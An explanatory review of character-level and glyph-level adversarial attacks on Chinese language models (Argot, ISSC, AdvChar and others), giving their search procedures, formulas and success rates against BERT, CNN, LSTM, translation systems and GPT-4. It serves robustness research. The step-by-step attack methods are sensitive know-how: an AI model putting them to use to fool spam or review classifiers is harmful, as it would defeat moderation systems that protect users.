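# Glyph-level and character-level attacks on Chinese language models, and why they transfer poorly to other scripts

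## Chinese characters, BERT and adversarial examples

A character-level attack on a Chinese language model replaces a few characters in a text so that the model gets it wrong while a human reader still understands it. If the attack chooses replacements that look similar to the originals, it is also a glyph-level attack. A glyph is the visible shape of a written sign, as distinct from its numeric code or its meaning. The target is usually a text classifier, which gives each text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a hotel review. Websites use these classifiers to sort reviews and catch spam, so researchers want to know how easily they fail.

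The first attacks of this kind on the Chinese version of BERT, a widely used language model, appeared in 2020. In *Expanding Scope*, Liu, Cai and Qi (2023) judged that character-level attacks on Chinese transfer poorly to other languages and produce clumsy sentences. Whether they are right depends partly on how Chinese writing works and partly on the form in which a model receives Chinese text.

### How Chinese text is built

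Chinese characters are made of components, which are made of strokes. The character 好 ("good"), for example, has the components 女 ("woman") and 子 ("child"). Many papers loosely call every component a radical. Words have one or more characters and are written without spaces between them. A character usually stands for one syllable and one unit of meaning. This makes Chinese a logographic script, meaning that its signs stand mainly for words or units of meaning, whereas the letters of an alphabet stand for sounds.

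Chinese words typically have two to four characters, according to *Automatic Generation of Adversarial Readable Chinese Texts* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). For example, 天气 ("weather") has two. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that works with words must first divide the text into them, a step called word segmentation.

Many Chinese characters are homophones. Most people type Chinese in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, and then pick the character they want from a list. Picking the wrong one is a common mistake, and readers are used to working out which character was meant. Characters that look alike cause similar mistakes. For example, 未 ("not yet") and 末 ("end") differ only in which of two horizontal strokes is longer.

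Chinese characters cannot be misspelled the way English words can. An English reader can be expected to understand "folish" as "foolish", but changing a component inside a Chinese character produces either another existing character or, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out, a shape that computers cannot print and models cannot take as input. Attacks on Chinese therefore mostly swap one real character for another. An exception is writing a character's components side by side, such as 女子 for 好, which readers can often put back together.

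### What BERT receives

BERT is a neural network for analysing text. It processes text as tokens, the units to which a model assigns vectors. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the network on a large body of English. They picked out 15% of the tokens, hid most of these, and had the network predict the originals from the text on both sides. To turn the trained network into a classifier, a developer adds one output layer and continues training on labelled examples.

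BERT's English model has a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. Common words get their own tokens, while rarer ones are split, so "johanson" becomes "johan" and "son". According to *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), the notes that accompany Google's public BERT code, the Chinese model of November 2018 splits text into characters, while all other languages are split into word pieces. The code puts a space on each side of every Chinese character before it splits the text. So 天气很好 ("the weather is good") becomes four tokens, and nothing in the input marks 天气 as a single word. The model card for Google's *Bert-base-chinese* lists a vocabulary of 21,128 tokens.

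Each token has a number that identifies its column in a large table. That column is the token's embedding, a vector of 768 values learned in training that represents the token in the model. BERT adds a vector for the token's position in the text and another for which sentence of a pair it belongs to. The sums then pass through 12 layers, in which each token's vector takes in information from all the others.

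One extra token, which corresponds to no character, stands in front of the text for the purpose of classification. Wang and Li (2020), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers*, write its final vector as h₀. The output layer reads only this vector. Leaving out a constant term, it computes

z = W h₀

where W is a table of weights with one row per label, and z holds one score per label. The label with the highest score is the classifier's answer, f(x). Rescaling the scores so that they are all positive and add up to one gives the classifier's confidence in each label.

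Chinese BERT does not use the shape of a character. It represents 未 and 末, which look almost identical, as two unrelated numbers, and learns about each only from the contexts in which it appears during training. Characters that sound alike also get unrelated numbers. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Sub-Character Tokenization for Chinese Pretrained Language Models* that treating characters as indivisible discards useful information about shape and sound. They also note that some later Chinese models, including CPM, have moved to subword tokens.

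An attack that misspells an English word tends to break it into shorter, less familiar pieces, or, in older models that store whole words, turn it into a generic "unknown" token. Either way, the classifier has less evidence to use. Swapping a Chinese character produces an ordinary token with its own associations (末 is the second half of 周末, "weekend"), so it can also add misleading evidence.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that make them

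Let f be a classifier and x a text that it labels correctly. A changed text x' is an adversarial example if

f(x') ≠ f(x)

while a reader still gives x' the original label. Both conditions are necessary. Take 这家酒店不好 ("this hotel is not good") and delete 不 ("not"). The classifier's answer should flip from negative to positive, and a reader's would too, so the classifier has made no mistake.

The idea comes from work on images, where an attacker can change a picture so slightly that nobody notices. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) observe in *TextBugger* that small changes to a text, by contrast, are usually easy to see. The second condition is therefore about whether readers still understand the text correctly, which they may do even if they notice every altered character.

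An attack program cannot ask a reader to judge each change, so it uses a similarity score instead. Li and colleagues require that a score S(x, x') between the original and altered texts stay above a fixed threshold. Liu, Cai and Qi turn both texts into vectors with a multilingual sentence encoder and, in the stricter version of their attacks, require a cosine similarity above 0.9. These scores also come from language models, and there is no guarantee that they fall when a change would bother a reader. Most papers therefore also show a sample of altered texts to volunteers.

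Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates black-box attacks in which the attacker receives confidence scores from harder ones in which the attacker receives only the final label. It calls attacks that fall between white-box and black-box "gray-box". White-box access is a strong assumption, but NIST reasonably studies it because it tests a system against the worst case.

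The two English forerunners that papers on Chinese cite most readily are TextBugger and HotFlip. TextBugger, which works in both white-box and black-box settings, alters important words with five kinds of "bug", including a stray space ("f oolish"), a dropped letter ("folish") and a look-alike character ("fo0lish"). HotFlip (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, posted in December 2017 and published in 2018) is a white-box method that uses gradients to choose which letter to flip. In one of its examples, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a sentence about a township's centenary changed a news classifier's prediction from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%.

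A black-box attack usually ranks words by deleting or masking each one in turn and measuring how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. It then starts with the word that caused the largest drop, tries replacements from a candidate set (the list of substitutes it may use for a given character or word), and keeps those that work. Argot, the system of Liu, Zhang and colleagues, works this way when it has no access to gradients.

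HotFlip avoids most of that trial and error by estimating the effect of each substitution from derivatives. If J is the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, then the estimated increase in J from replacing character a with character b at one position is the derivative of J with respect to b minus the derivative with respect to a. One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every position and every character. The estimate is approximate because it treats the network as linear between a and b.

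The size of the script affects both settings. A text of 20 characters in a 26-letter alphabet allows 500 single-character replacements. With 5,000 characters to choose from, a plausible number for everyday Chinese, a text of the same length allows nearly 100,000. Wang and Li consider HotFlip inefficient for Chinese for this reason, and designed AdvChar, their own gradient-guided attack, to handle thousands of characters.

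An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must make it output a specific wrong label t, chosen in advance, so that f(x') = t. The two are equivalent when there are only two labels, as in most sentiment tests, but a targeted attack is considerably harder with 14 news categories.

### How researchers score an attack

The success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the model's output changes as the attacker wants. Over a set of N altered texts whose correct labels are y, Wang and Li define it as follows:

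- untargeted success rate = (number of texts with f(x') ≠ y) / N
- targeted success rate = (number of texts with f(x') = t) / N

The success rate depends on which texts N includes. Liu, Cai and Qi skip any text that the model already misclassifies before the attack, though the formulas do not require this. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 texts right and an attack flips 450 of those. The success rate is 50% if N covers only the 900. It rises to 55% if N covers all 1,000 and the other 100 stay wrong, because errors the model made before the attack then count as successes.

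The modification rate is the share of characters in a text that the attack changed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report it as an average over successful attacks, which excludes texts where the attack made many changes and still failed. Other papers use slightly different measures, so comparing their figures requires some care. Wang and Li count altered characters without dividing by length, so two changes in a short headline count the same as two changes in a long description. TextBugger reports the share of words changed. The sentence 今天天气很好 ("the weather is good today") has six characters but four words, so replacing the single character 气 alters 17% of the characters and 25% of the words.

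### Two meanings of "transfer"

Papers on this subject use the word "transfer" for two unrelated things.

Model-to-model transfer occurs when a text altered to fool one model also fools another. An attacker with no inside access to a system can build a substitute model, attack it using its gradients, and send the resulting texts to the real target. Li and colleagues measured this transfer in English. Film reviews they altered to fool their own simple classifier fooled it 92.7% of the time and Microsoft's Azure service 39.5% of the time. The Azure result was the highest for film reviews on any outside system, and most of the others were between 15% and 30%.

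Script-to-script transfer means that a method designed for one writing system also works in another, given the right dictionaries and character lists. Liu, Zhang and colleagues use "transfer" in this sense when they conclude that the common English methods do not transfer directly to Chinese. They kept two of TextBugger's five operations in modified form and added three new ones based on the shape, sound and splitting of characters.

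An attack's success across Chinese models is no evidence that the same method works in other scripts. Replacing 未 with 末 in a sentence might mislead every Chinese classifier on the market, but that would not show whether look-alike swaps work in Arabic or Thai.

### The claim of 2023

In their review of earlier work, Liu, Cai and Qi name three Chinese methods, including Argot, that they consider applicable only to Chinese. They describe two of the three as aiming to make classifiers more robust. After discussing AdvChar, they write that "these character-level attacks", apparently meaning all four methods, "extend poorly to other languages" and are prone to "out-of-context partial substitutions that impact fluency".

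The first part is about transfer between scripts. Liu, Cai and Qi cite no experiment for it, and their own experiments are all in Chinese. It also fits poorly with the expectation of Liu, Zhang and colleagues that their method, Argot, would work for Korean and Japanese. They took those languages to share the relevant properties but left the test for later.

An attack that works character by character can change only half of a word. If it turns 天气 ("weather") into 天汽, the new second character has the same sound and nearly the same shape, but the pair is no longer a Chinese word. Liu, Cai and Qi call this a partial substitution. To avoid it, they first segment the text with a free tool named Jieba, then attack whole words. Their main method replaces words with synonyms.

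A substitution can make a sentence less fluent without changing its meaning. Most readers would take 天汽 for a typing error and carry on, so the sentence reads badly but keeps its label, and it would count as an adversarial example under the definition above. A smooth synonym can instead shift the meaning without any visible fault. Liu, Cai and Qi asked volunteers to rate the fluency of altered Chinese sentences, including some with homophones and look-alikes, so there are data bearing on the fluency half of the claim. They are optimistic that their general procedure will carry over to other languages, but unsure that it would combine a high success rate with fluent sentences outside Chinese and English.

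## Black-box experiments with look-alike characters

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced Argot as a purely black-box attack that relied on the classifier's confidence scores. In the 2022 journal version, Liu, Zhang and colleagues added tests on BERT and a white-box variant. The other detailed source of figures on look-alike swaps against classifiers is a 2024 paper on ISSC, an attack that uses far more queries per text.

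### How Argot alters a text

Argot segments the text with Jieba, then ranks the words by importance with the usual black-box method of deleting each in turn. It alters only the top-ranked words so that the rest of the text stays readable.

It starts with the most important word and tries five changes:

- a look-alike in place of one or more of the word's characters
- another word with the same pinyin, or with pinyin that people often confuse with it (an and ang, in and ing, en and eng, z and zh, c and ch, s and sh)
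- a character split into its components, as in 女子 for 好, but only where the components stand side by side or one partly encloses the other
- the same characters in a different order, as in 气天 for 天气
- a synonym from a dictionary

Each change gives a new text, and Argot sends all five to the classifier. If one of them gets a wrong label, the attack has succeeded and stops. Otherwise Argot moves on to the next important word. If it reaches the end of the list without success, it keeps the altered text with the highest score and starts a new round from there. In an untargeted attack, the score is the fall in confidence in the original label y:

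L = P(y | x) − P(y | x')

Here P(y | x) is the classifier's confidence in y for the text x. In a targeted attack, the score is the rise in confidence in the target label t:

L = P(t | x') − P(t | x)

With ten important words, a round takes at most 50 queries and adds one change to the text. Argot keeps only one text per round, which keeps the number of queries low, but it cannot go back to a change that came second in an early round, even if that change would have combined well with a later one.

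### How Argot finds a look-alike

To find a look-alike for a character, Argot first looks up the character's components in an open-source dictionary. It then tries every way of replacing one component with another from the full list of Chinese components, deleting one, or adding one. Most of the results are not real characters, and Argot discards them.

Argot ranks the remaining characters with a Siamese network, which consists of two small, identical image networks that share parameters and have three convolutional layers each. Each network reduces a picture of one character to a list of features, and the distance between the two lists determines a similarity score. Argot uses the character with the highest score as the look-alike. Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 16,008 pairs of similar characters from an open-source collection.

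One of the paper's examples is a positive review: 很不错呀，已经用了半个月了 ("very good, I've been using it for half a month"). The character 很 ("very") has the components 彳 and 艮. Replacing 彳 gives real characters such as 恨 ("hate"), 根 ("root") and 狠 ("ruthless"). Replacing 艮 can give 往 ("towards"), and deleting 彳 leaves 艮, itself a character. Argot substituted 狠, whose left side 犭 closely resembles 彳. Changing that one character out of twelve switched a classifier's label from positive to negative. A Chinese reader would take 狠不错 for a typing error, but the classifier received a different token, probably one that had appeared more often in complaints than in praise in its training data.

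很 and 狠 are also homophones, both pronounced hěn, so Argot's pinyin change could have produced the same swap. This overlap is common because many Chinese characters combine a component that hints at the meaning with one that hints at the sound, and characters that share a sound component often look and sound alike. Counts of how often "shape" or "sound" fooled a classifier therefore don't cleanly separate the two.

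The search returns only one look-alike per character, chosen for its shape alone, so it never tries a slightly less similar character that would mislead the classifier more. It also works by editing components, which suits pairs like 很 and 狠 better than 未 and 末. Both 未 and 末 add a single stroke to 木 ("tree"), so a list of components may not distinguish them.

### Argot's results

The 2020 experiments used two kinds of classifier that are older and simpler than BERT. A CNN (convolutional neural network) detects short patterns of neighbouring tokens. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text in order and carries information forward. Zhang and colleagues built two versions of each, one with characters as tokens and one with words. For the untargeted attacks they used 31,659 reviews of hotels, books and electronic products, with a fifth set aside for validation. The classifiers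 labelled about 90% of the reviews correctly before the attack.

The white-box columns in this table come from the journal version:

| Classifier | Black-box success | Characters changed | White-box success | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, characters | 93.73% | 14% | 99.73% | 10% |
| CNN, words | 98.31% | 9% | 97.88% | 13% |
| LSTM, characters | 99.73% | 13% | 99.93% | 10% |
| LSTM, words | 99.05% | 9% | 98.99% | 12% |

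The reviews averaged about 80 characters, so the black-box attack typically changed 7 to 11 characters per review. That is more than the example with 很 suggests.

The white-box variant uses gradients only to rank the words. It measures how sensitive the classifier's output is to each token's embedding eᵢ,

S(i) = ‖ ∂P(y | x) / ∂eᵢ ‖

and then tries the same kinds of change as before. (On character-based models it leaves out shuffling, because it ranks single characters.) Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that white-box attacks succeed more often and change less. Their untargeted results bear this out for the character-based classifiers only. Against the word-based ones, deleting words and watching the confidence worked slightly better than gradients, and it required fewer changes. Gradients do save time on long texts, since one calculation ranks every word.

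Zhang and colleagues also conclude that character-based models are more robust than word-based ones. The modification rates support this, but the success rates support it less clearly, because the character-based LSTM was the easiest of the four models to fool. In the journal version, they offer the plausible explanation that word-based models depend on word segmentation, and a single wrong character can turn a familiar word into one missing from the model's vocabulary. In one example, replacing 年 ("year") with 碾 ("roller") in a date changed the label of a notice about exam results from "education" to "affairs".

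Targeted attacks on the CNNs used news articles of about 1,000 characters on five topics. Against the word-based CNN, Argot succeeded at least 96.6% of the time and changed between 1% and 14% of the characters. The character-based CNN was harder to fool. Argot did worst at getting education articles classified as sports, where it succeeded on 84% of the texts and had to change 37% of the characters, or several hundred in an average article.

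BERT also proved harder to fool. In the journal version, black-box Argot succeeded against the base model 81.47% of the time and changed 37% of the characters. A version of BERT trained to predict whole hidden words instead of single characters gave almost the same success rate (81.16%), with 32% changed. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with a revised training procedure, lowered the success rate to 78.10%, with 39% changed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues call the improvement over the older models "quite limited", which is fair for the success rates but not for the modification rates. In a text of 80 characters, 37% is about 30, roughly three times as many as the CNNs and LSTMs required. The favourable reader study in the 2020 paper predates these tests, and its results can't be assumed to hold for texts altered this heavily.

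### Which changes did the work

Pinyin swaps made up the largest share of the changes in Argot's successful texts. Look-alikes also contributed heavily against character-based models, as did shuffling against word-based ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute pinyin's lead partly to its larger candidate set, since a character may have dozens of homophones, while Argot's look-alike search returns only one replacement.

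The journal version also tested each change alone. Look-alike swaps succeeded against the character-based CNN about 80% of the time, compared with about 70% for pinyin swaps, although the full attack used pinyin swaps more often. Using all five changes together raised the success rate and reduced the number of characters that Argot had to alter.

Liu, Cai and Qi describe Argot as a black-box attack that performs a "glyph-level transformation". That description is too narrow, because more of Argot's changes are based on sound than on shape. The omission matters for their claim about other languages, because a script could lack look-alike characters and still have plenty of homophones.

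### ISSC and the sound-shape code

Argot treats shape and sound as separate options. ISSC, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Adaptive Immune-based Sound-Shape Code Substitution for Adversarial Chinese Text Attacks*, looks for replacements that resemble the original character in both. It relies on the sound-shape code, a string of 11 letters and digits that earlier researchers used to correct Chinese spelling errors. The first part records a character's pronunciation, divided into the initial consonant, the rest of the syllable and the tone. The second part records the character's layout, stroke count and four-corner code, which comes from an old dictionary system that assigns a digit to the shape in each corner.

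For example, the rare characters 骛 and 鹜 are both pronounced wù. Their codes, 5J04218127C and 5J04218127E, differ only in the last place, which gives the stroke count (12 and 14). ISSC measures similarity in sound and shape separately, by the longest stretch two codes share, and puts the most similar words in the candidate set.

Wang and colleagues show how three attacks altered the word 气象台 ("weather station") in the same forecast. Argot changed it to 气豚台, in which 豚 ("piglet") looks somewhat like 象 but sounds nothing like it. Liu, Cai and Qi's attack produced 其象台, in which 其 sounds like 气 apart from the tone but has a different shape. ISSC produced 乞象台, in which 乞 resembles 气 in both sound and shape. All three attacks changed the news category the model assigned to the forecast.

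### The immune search

ISSC also searches differently. An "immune algorithm" borrows its vocabulary from biology, but in practice it keeps a population of altered texts and improves them over several rounds. ISSC begins with 40 copies of the original, each with one randomly chosen word replaced. It scores each copy x' as

S(x') = 1 − P(y | x') − 0.5ρ(x')

The first two terms reward low confidence in the correct label y. The last term, ρ, is the share of the population that differs from x' by at most three words. Subtracting it penalises texts that closely resemble many others, so that the population does not converge too early on similar texts.

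In each round, ISSC makes five clones of each text in the better half of the population, makes a further random change to most of the clones, and keeps the best clone of each text. Texts in the worse half go through "vaccination", in which each word has a 50% chance of being replaced by the corresponding word in the best text found so far. The search ends when the classifier makes a mistake, or after 30 rounds.

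ISSC avoids two weaknesses that Wang and colleagues see in Argot. Argot fixes the order of the important words in advance, although their importance shifts as the text is changed. It also follows a single sequence of changes, while ISSC can develop several and combine them.

### ISSC compared with Argot

Wang and colleagues ran both attacks on 500 randomly chosen texts from each of five datasets. They attacked BERT and three related models (RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT) on all five datasets, and a CNN and an LSTM on only two, which makes 24 pairings of model and dataset. On average, ISSC succeeded 97.27% of the time and changed 12.29% of the characters, while Argot succeeded 94.68% of the time and changed 14.88%. The attack of Liu, Cai and Qi succeeded 95.01% of the time but changed 17.93%.

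ISSC matched or beat Argot's success rate in every pairing. The average gap is small, though, and nearly a third of it comes from one pairing, the LSTM on news texts, where Argot managed only 74.04% and ISSC 93.00%. The results for BERT are more typical:

| Dataset | Average length in characters | Argot: success | Argot: changed | ISSC: success | ISSC: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinanews (news topics) | 116 | 89.39% | 18.73% | 93.51% | 13.85% |
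| ChnSentiCorp (reviews) | 108 | 90.41% | 19.40% | 96.16% | 13.36% |
| Ctrip (hotel reviews) | 139 | 96.83% | 9.62% | 97.04% | 7.04% |
| JD (shopping reviews) | 43 | 96.22% | 27.06% | 97.06% | 26.70% |
| OCNLI (inference) | 24 | 96.00% | 7.02% | 98.00% | 8.14% |

In OCNLI, unlike in the other datasets, the model receives two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The attacks could alter only the first sentence. OCNLI was the only dataset where Argot changed fewer characters than ISSC.

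Targeted attacks were again harder. When Wang and colleagues tried to make BERT assign a particular news category, ISSC succeeded 80.89% of the time for one category and 78.81% for another. Argot succeeded 63.17% and 74.76% of the time, respectively, and changed nearly 30% of the characters.

The paper's experiments suggest that ISSC's lead owes more to its immune search than to its sound-shape code. Wang and colleagues also tested the code with a simple search that ranks words by deletion, much as Argot does. Against BERT, this version succeeded on 87.88% of the news texts and 88.27% of the ChnSentiCorp reviews, changing more than 22% of the characters in both cases. These results are slightly worse than Argot's on every measure. The code outperformed Argot only when combined with the immune search. Nobody has reported combining Argot's five changes with an immune search, which might do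 just as well.

ISSC's better search made 3,707 queries per text on average and took about 60 seconds, while Argot made 221 and took seven. Against BERT on news texts, ISSC averaged 7,334 queries. The published settings account for only about half of these, since 40 texts at the start and up to 120 new ones in each of 30 rounds come to at most 3,640. The program presumably queries the model at other points too, perhaps to compare several substitutes for the same word. Without vaccination, the same test took 9,621 queries and succeeded slightly less often. A service that charges for queries or limits them would be a serious obstacle to ISSC and a much smaller one to Argot.

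### Do the altered texts fool other models?

An attacker who cannot make thousands of queries might prepare the texts on another model. Wang and colleagues tested this by altering ChnSentiCorp reviews to fool DistilBERT and then giving the same texts to five other classifiers. The figures are the share of reviews that each classifier still labelled correctly:

| Classifier | Before the attack | Argot's texts | ISSC's texts |
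|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 89.83% | 75.88% | 68.67% |
| LSTM | 88.50% | 74.12% | 72.53% |
| BERT | 95.50% | 86.28% | 80.04% |
| RoBERTa | 95.80% | 92.92% | 85.19% |
| ALBERT | 94.50% | 87.17% | 77.04% |

ISSC's texts transferred better than Argot's to every model, but they were still much less effective against models other than the one ISSC had attacked. ISSC fooled DistilBERT on 98.73% of these reviews, yet BERT still labelled four out of five correctly. The high success rates of black-box attacks depend on tuning each text to a particular classifier. A wrong character makes other classifiers somewhat less reliable but does not often change their answer.

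Wang and colleagues also took 100 news texts that had fooled BERT and entered them by hand into GPT-4, a large language model released in 2023. ISSC's texts fooled GPT-4 20% of the time and Argot's 17%. With only 100 texts, that difference could easily be due to chance. The paper does not report how often GPT-4 mislabelled the original texts, so the results have no baseline. Some of the news categories also overlap.

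### Why Argot's BERT figures differ

The journal version reports an 81.47% success rate for Argot on BERT, with 37% of characters changed. Argot did better on all five datasets in the tests by Wang and colleagues, succeeding 89% to 97% of the time with 7% to 27% of characters changed. Their higher figures are surprising because researchers who rebuild a rival's method have little reason to make it look good.

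The choice of texts probably explains much of it. Against the same kind of model, Argot had to change 27% of the characters in JD's shopping reviews but less than 10% in Ctrip's hotel reviews. Liu, Zhang and colleagues collected reviews of several kinds of product, and that mix may have been harder.

The programs differed as well. Wang and colleagues wrote their own version of Argot from the original paper and added two rules that stopped it from changing very common function words or changing any word twice. These rules would lower the modification rate. Their version may also have found different look-alikes. It offered 凳 ("stool") to replace 骛, two characters that few readers would consider similar.

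A third possible explanation is that the two papers may count successes differently. Wang and colleagues evidently left out texts that the model had misclassified before the attack, because with all 500 texts in the denominator every success rate would be a multiple of 0.2%, and most are not. Liu, Zhang and colleagues define their rate over the validation set. If they counted the whole set but credited Argot only with texts that BERT had first labelled correctly, their 81.47% would be about 86% with the misclassified texts left out. That would close part of the gap in success rates but would not affect the modification rate.

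Neither paper tests these explanations, so the two sets of figures should not be ranked together. In both, however, Argot had to change more of a text to fool BERT than to fool a CNN. Wang and colleagues found that it changed 18.73% for BERT and 11.38% for the CNN on news texts, and 19.40% and 8.61% on ChnSentiCorp.

### 未 and 末 in machine translation

Look-alikes can also mislead programs that translate Chinese. *Vision-fused Attack* (Xue, Hao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method by replacing 未 with 末. This swap would, for example, turn 未来 ("future") into 末来, which is not a word but is easy to misread as the original.

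The attack first translates the English reference translation back into Chinese, which gives it a paraphrase to work from as well as the original sentence. A separate BERT model ranks the words, so the attack does not need the translation system's gradients. For each character, the attack collects look-alikes by finding characters that share a component with it and by comparing images of characters pixel by pixel. The pixel comparison can find pairs such as 未 and 末 even when a component dictionary does not separate them. The attack then replaces at most one character per word and fewer than 20% of the characters in the sentence. Finally, it rejects the altered sentence if an image of it looks too different from an image of the original.

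Translation models don't output labels, so Xue and colleagues measure success with BLEU, which scores how closely a machine translation matches a human one. They count an attack as successful if it cuts the score by more than half. By this measure, their attack succeeded on 38.2%, 38.4% and 29.9% of sentences in three standard Chinese-English test sets, compared with 23.4%, 21.2% and 26.6% for the best competing method. These rates can't be compared with those for Argot and ISSC, which measure how often a model chose the wrong one of two labels.

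Xue and colleagues also compared their two sources of look-alikes on the first test set. Candidates from the pixel comparison succeeded 47.6% of the time when used alone, and candidates with shared components 28.3%, though the sentences with shared components looked slightly more like the originals. The way an attack defines "look-alike" therefore has a large effect on its success. Argot relies on components and takes only the top result, so its success rate probably understates how effective shape alone can be.

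The altered sentences also worsened translations by larger models that the attack had not used. The success rate on the first test set was 38.5% for LLaMA-13B and 28.1% for GPT-3.5, but only 21.1% for Baichuan and 22.3% for ERNIE, two models developed in China. Xue and colleagues suggest that training on a lot of Chinese text makes a model tolerate look-alikes somewhat as human readers do. This is plausible because Chinese text from the internet contains many such typing errors. But the four models, all from 2022 or 2023, differed in many other ways, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the training data.

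### Attacks from 2025

Recent Chinese work has mostly refined the two parts that Argot and ISSC share, the candidate set and the search. *Chinese Adversarial Examples Generation Based on Adaptive Beam Search Algorithm* (Xia and Zhang, 2025) presents an attack called BSCA. It rates each replacement by how far it departs from the original character in structure, sound and form, and it limits both the number of changes and the shift in meaning. Its beam search keeps several of the best partial results at each step, compared with one for Argot and a population of 40 for ISSC.

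Xia and Zhang tested BSCA on a CNN, a recurrent network (the family that includes LSTMs) and BERT, in two language tasks. It lowered accuracy by at least 63.84 percentage points and did so more efficiently than the methods they compared it with. This drop is not directly comparable to a success rate. If a classifier starts at 95% accuracy, the same drop leaves it at about 31%, which means the attack flipped roughly two thirds of the answers that had been correct. Because 63.84 points is the smallest drop across all the tests, BSCA may be about as strong as Argot and ISSC, but the figure does not show that it is stronger.

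Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal adversarial example generation method for Chinese text classification*, focus on choosing which positions in a text to attack. They combine the classifier's confidence with the output of a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from its context. If the predictions for a position vary widely, they treat that position as more sensitive. The replacements come from dictionaries, a network that compares the shapes of characters, and the masked language model, so the attack can use shape, sound or meaning. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* describes an attack with a wider set of candidates, drawn from a graph that links Chinese characters by chains of association.

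Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Chinese adversarial text generation method based on punctuation insertion*, insert punctuation between characters instead of replacing them. Their method is aimed at robust pre-trained models. It requires no search for look-alikes and does not depend on any property of Chinese characters.

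## White-box experiments with gradient-guided character swaps

Argot and ISSC find replacements by trying them on the classifier. AdvChar, the white-box attack that Wang and Li published in 2020, instead relies mostly on gradients to choose both the characters to change and their replacements. The replacements don't have to resemble the originals in shape or sound, so AdvChar is a character-level attack but not a glyph-level one.

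### How AdvChar searches

Gradients describe the effects of small changes, but there is no small change from one character to another. A position in a text holds 未 or 末 and nothing in between. The 768 numbers in an embedding, however, can change by any amount, so AdvChar searches among embeddings and converts the result back into characters:

1. Look up the embedding eᵢ of each character in the text, and give each a perturbation eᵢ*, a second list of 768 numbers that starts at zero.
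2. Add the two: eᵢ' = eᵢ + eᵢ*.
3. Snap each eᵢ' to the character whose embedding is nearest. This gives a readable text x'.
4. Run the classifier on x' and compute the loss L = ‖e*‖ + c · g(x').
5. Adjust the perturbation in the direction that lowers L, and return to step 2.

AdvChar repeats this for up to 100 rounds, changing only the perturbation and keeping the classifier's parameters fixed. The term ‖e*‖ is the size of the perturbation. The search keeps it small, so most of the shifted vectors are still closest to their original characters, and those characters don't change.

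The other term, g, measures how far the classifier is from the desired mistake. Wang and Li adapted it from an attack on image classifiers. If z'ᵢ is the classifier's raw score for label i on the altered text, y the correct label and t the target label, then

- untargeted: g(x') = max( z'_y − max_{i≠y} z'ᵢ , −κ )
- targeted: g(x') = max( max_{i≠t} z'ᵢ − z'_t , −κ )

In an untargeted attack, g is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. In a targeted attack, g is the highest score among labels other than the target t, minus the score of t. Either attack succeeds when g falls below zero.

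The constant κ sets how far the wrong label's score should lead the correct label's. Suppose a headline about schools scores 6 for "education" and 2 for "society", so that g = 4. A swap that changes the scores to 3 and 5 makes the classifier wrong, and the difference becomes −2. With κ = 0, g cannot fall below 0, so further swaps cannot lower it. With κ = 5, the search continues until "society" leads by 5, at which point the classifier's confidence in "society" is about 148 times its confidence in "education".

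The constant c sets how much a drop in g counts against the size of the perturbation. With c = 5 and κ = 5, the drop in g from 4 to −2 takes 30 off the loss, so the swap is worthwhile if it adds less than 30 to the size of the perturbation. With a higher c, the search accepts larger changes to the text for the same drop in g.

### A two-dimensional example

To illustrate the snapping step, suppose each character is represented by two numbers instead of 768. The original character is at (0, 0) and its only neighbour is at (1, 0). A perturbation of 0.4 towards the neighbour gives (0.4, 0), which is 0.4 from the original and 0.6 from the neighbour, so the vector snaps back and the text is unchanged. A perturbation of 0.6 gives (0.6, 0), which is closer to the neighbour, so the neighbour replaces the original character.

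The classifier receives the neighbour's embedding, (1, 0), rather than (0.6, 0), so shifts of 0.6 and 0.9 have the same effect on its answer, and a shift of 0.4 has none. The size term still penalises all three, so over many rounds it pulls shifts that have no effect, such as the 0.4, back towards zero.

The way AdvChar measures the size of a change also affects how many characters it alters. The usual formula takes the square root of the sum of squares, so two shifts of 0.6 in different characters have a combined size of about 0.85, smaller than a single shift of 1.2. This favours spreading a change over several characters. Adding absolute values instead gives 1.2 in both cases. When Wang and Li switched to absolute values, with c and κ both at 10, targeted attacks on news titles changed 2.0 characters on average instead of 3.0, but the success rate fell from 94.5% to 79.7%. They kept the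 usual formula for their main tests.

### The missing gradient

Step 5 needs a gradient, but the snapping step has no usable one. In the example, the output stays constant as the shift grows from 0 to 0.5, jumps at 0.5, and then stays constant again. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. If AdvChar used that derivative, the attack term would never change the perturbation, which would stay at its starting value of zero.

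Wang and Li write the update as ordinary gradient descent and do not explain how they pass the gradient through the snapping step. The usual remedy is to compute the classifier's output from the snapped characters but ignore the snapping when computing the gradient. The gradient at the snapped embedding then applies directly to the perturbation. AdvChar presumably does something similar, because it could not work otherwise.

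Optimising embeddings and then taking the nearest word is only an approximation. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) attributes "high bias" to such methods in its short survey of gradient attacks on text. The gradient is calculated for the optimised vector, but the classifier receives the nearest word's vector, so the best change according to the gradient may not be the best in practice. Some attacks reduce the bias by steering the perturbation towards existing embeddings, but these lie so far apart that the search becomes unstable. Others use Gumbel-Softmax sampling, which replaces the discrete choice of a token with a random, weighted one that has a gradient.

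### What AdvChar did to Chinese BERT

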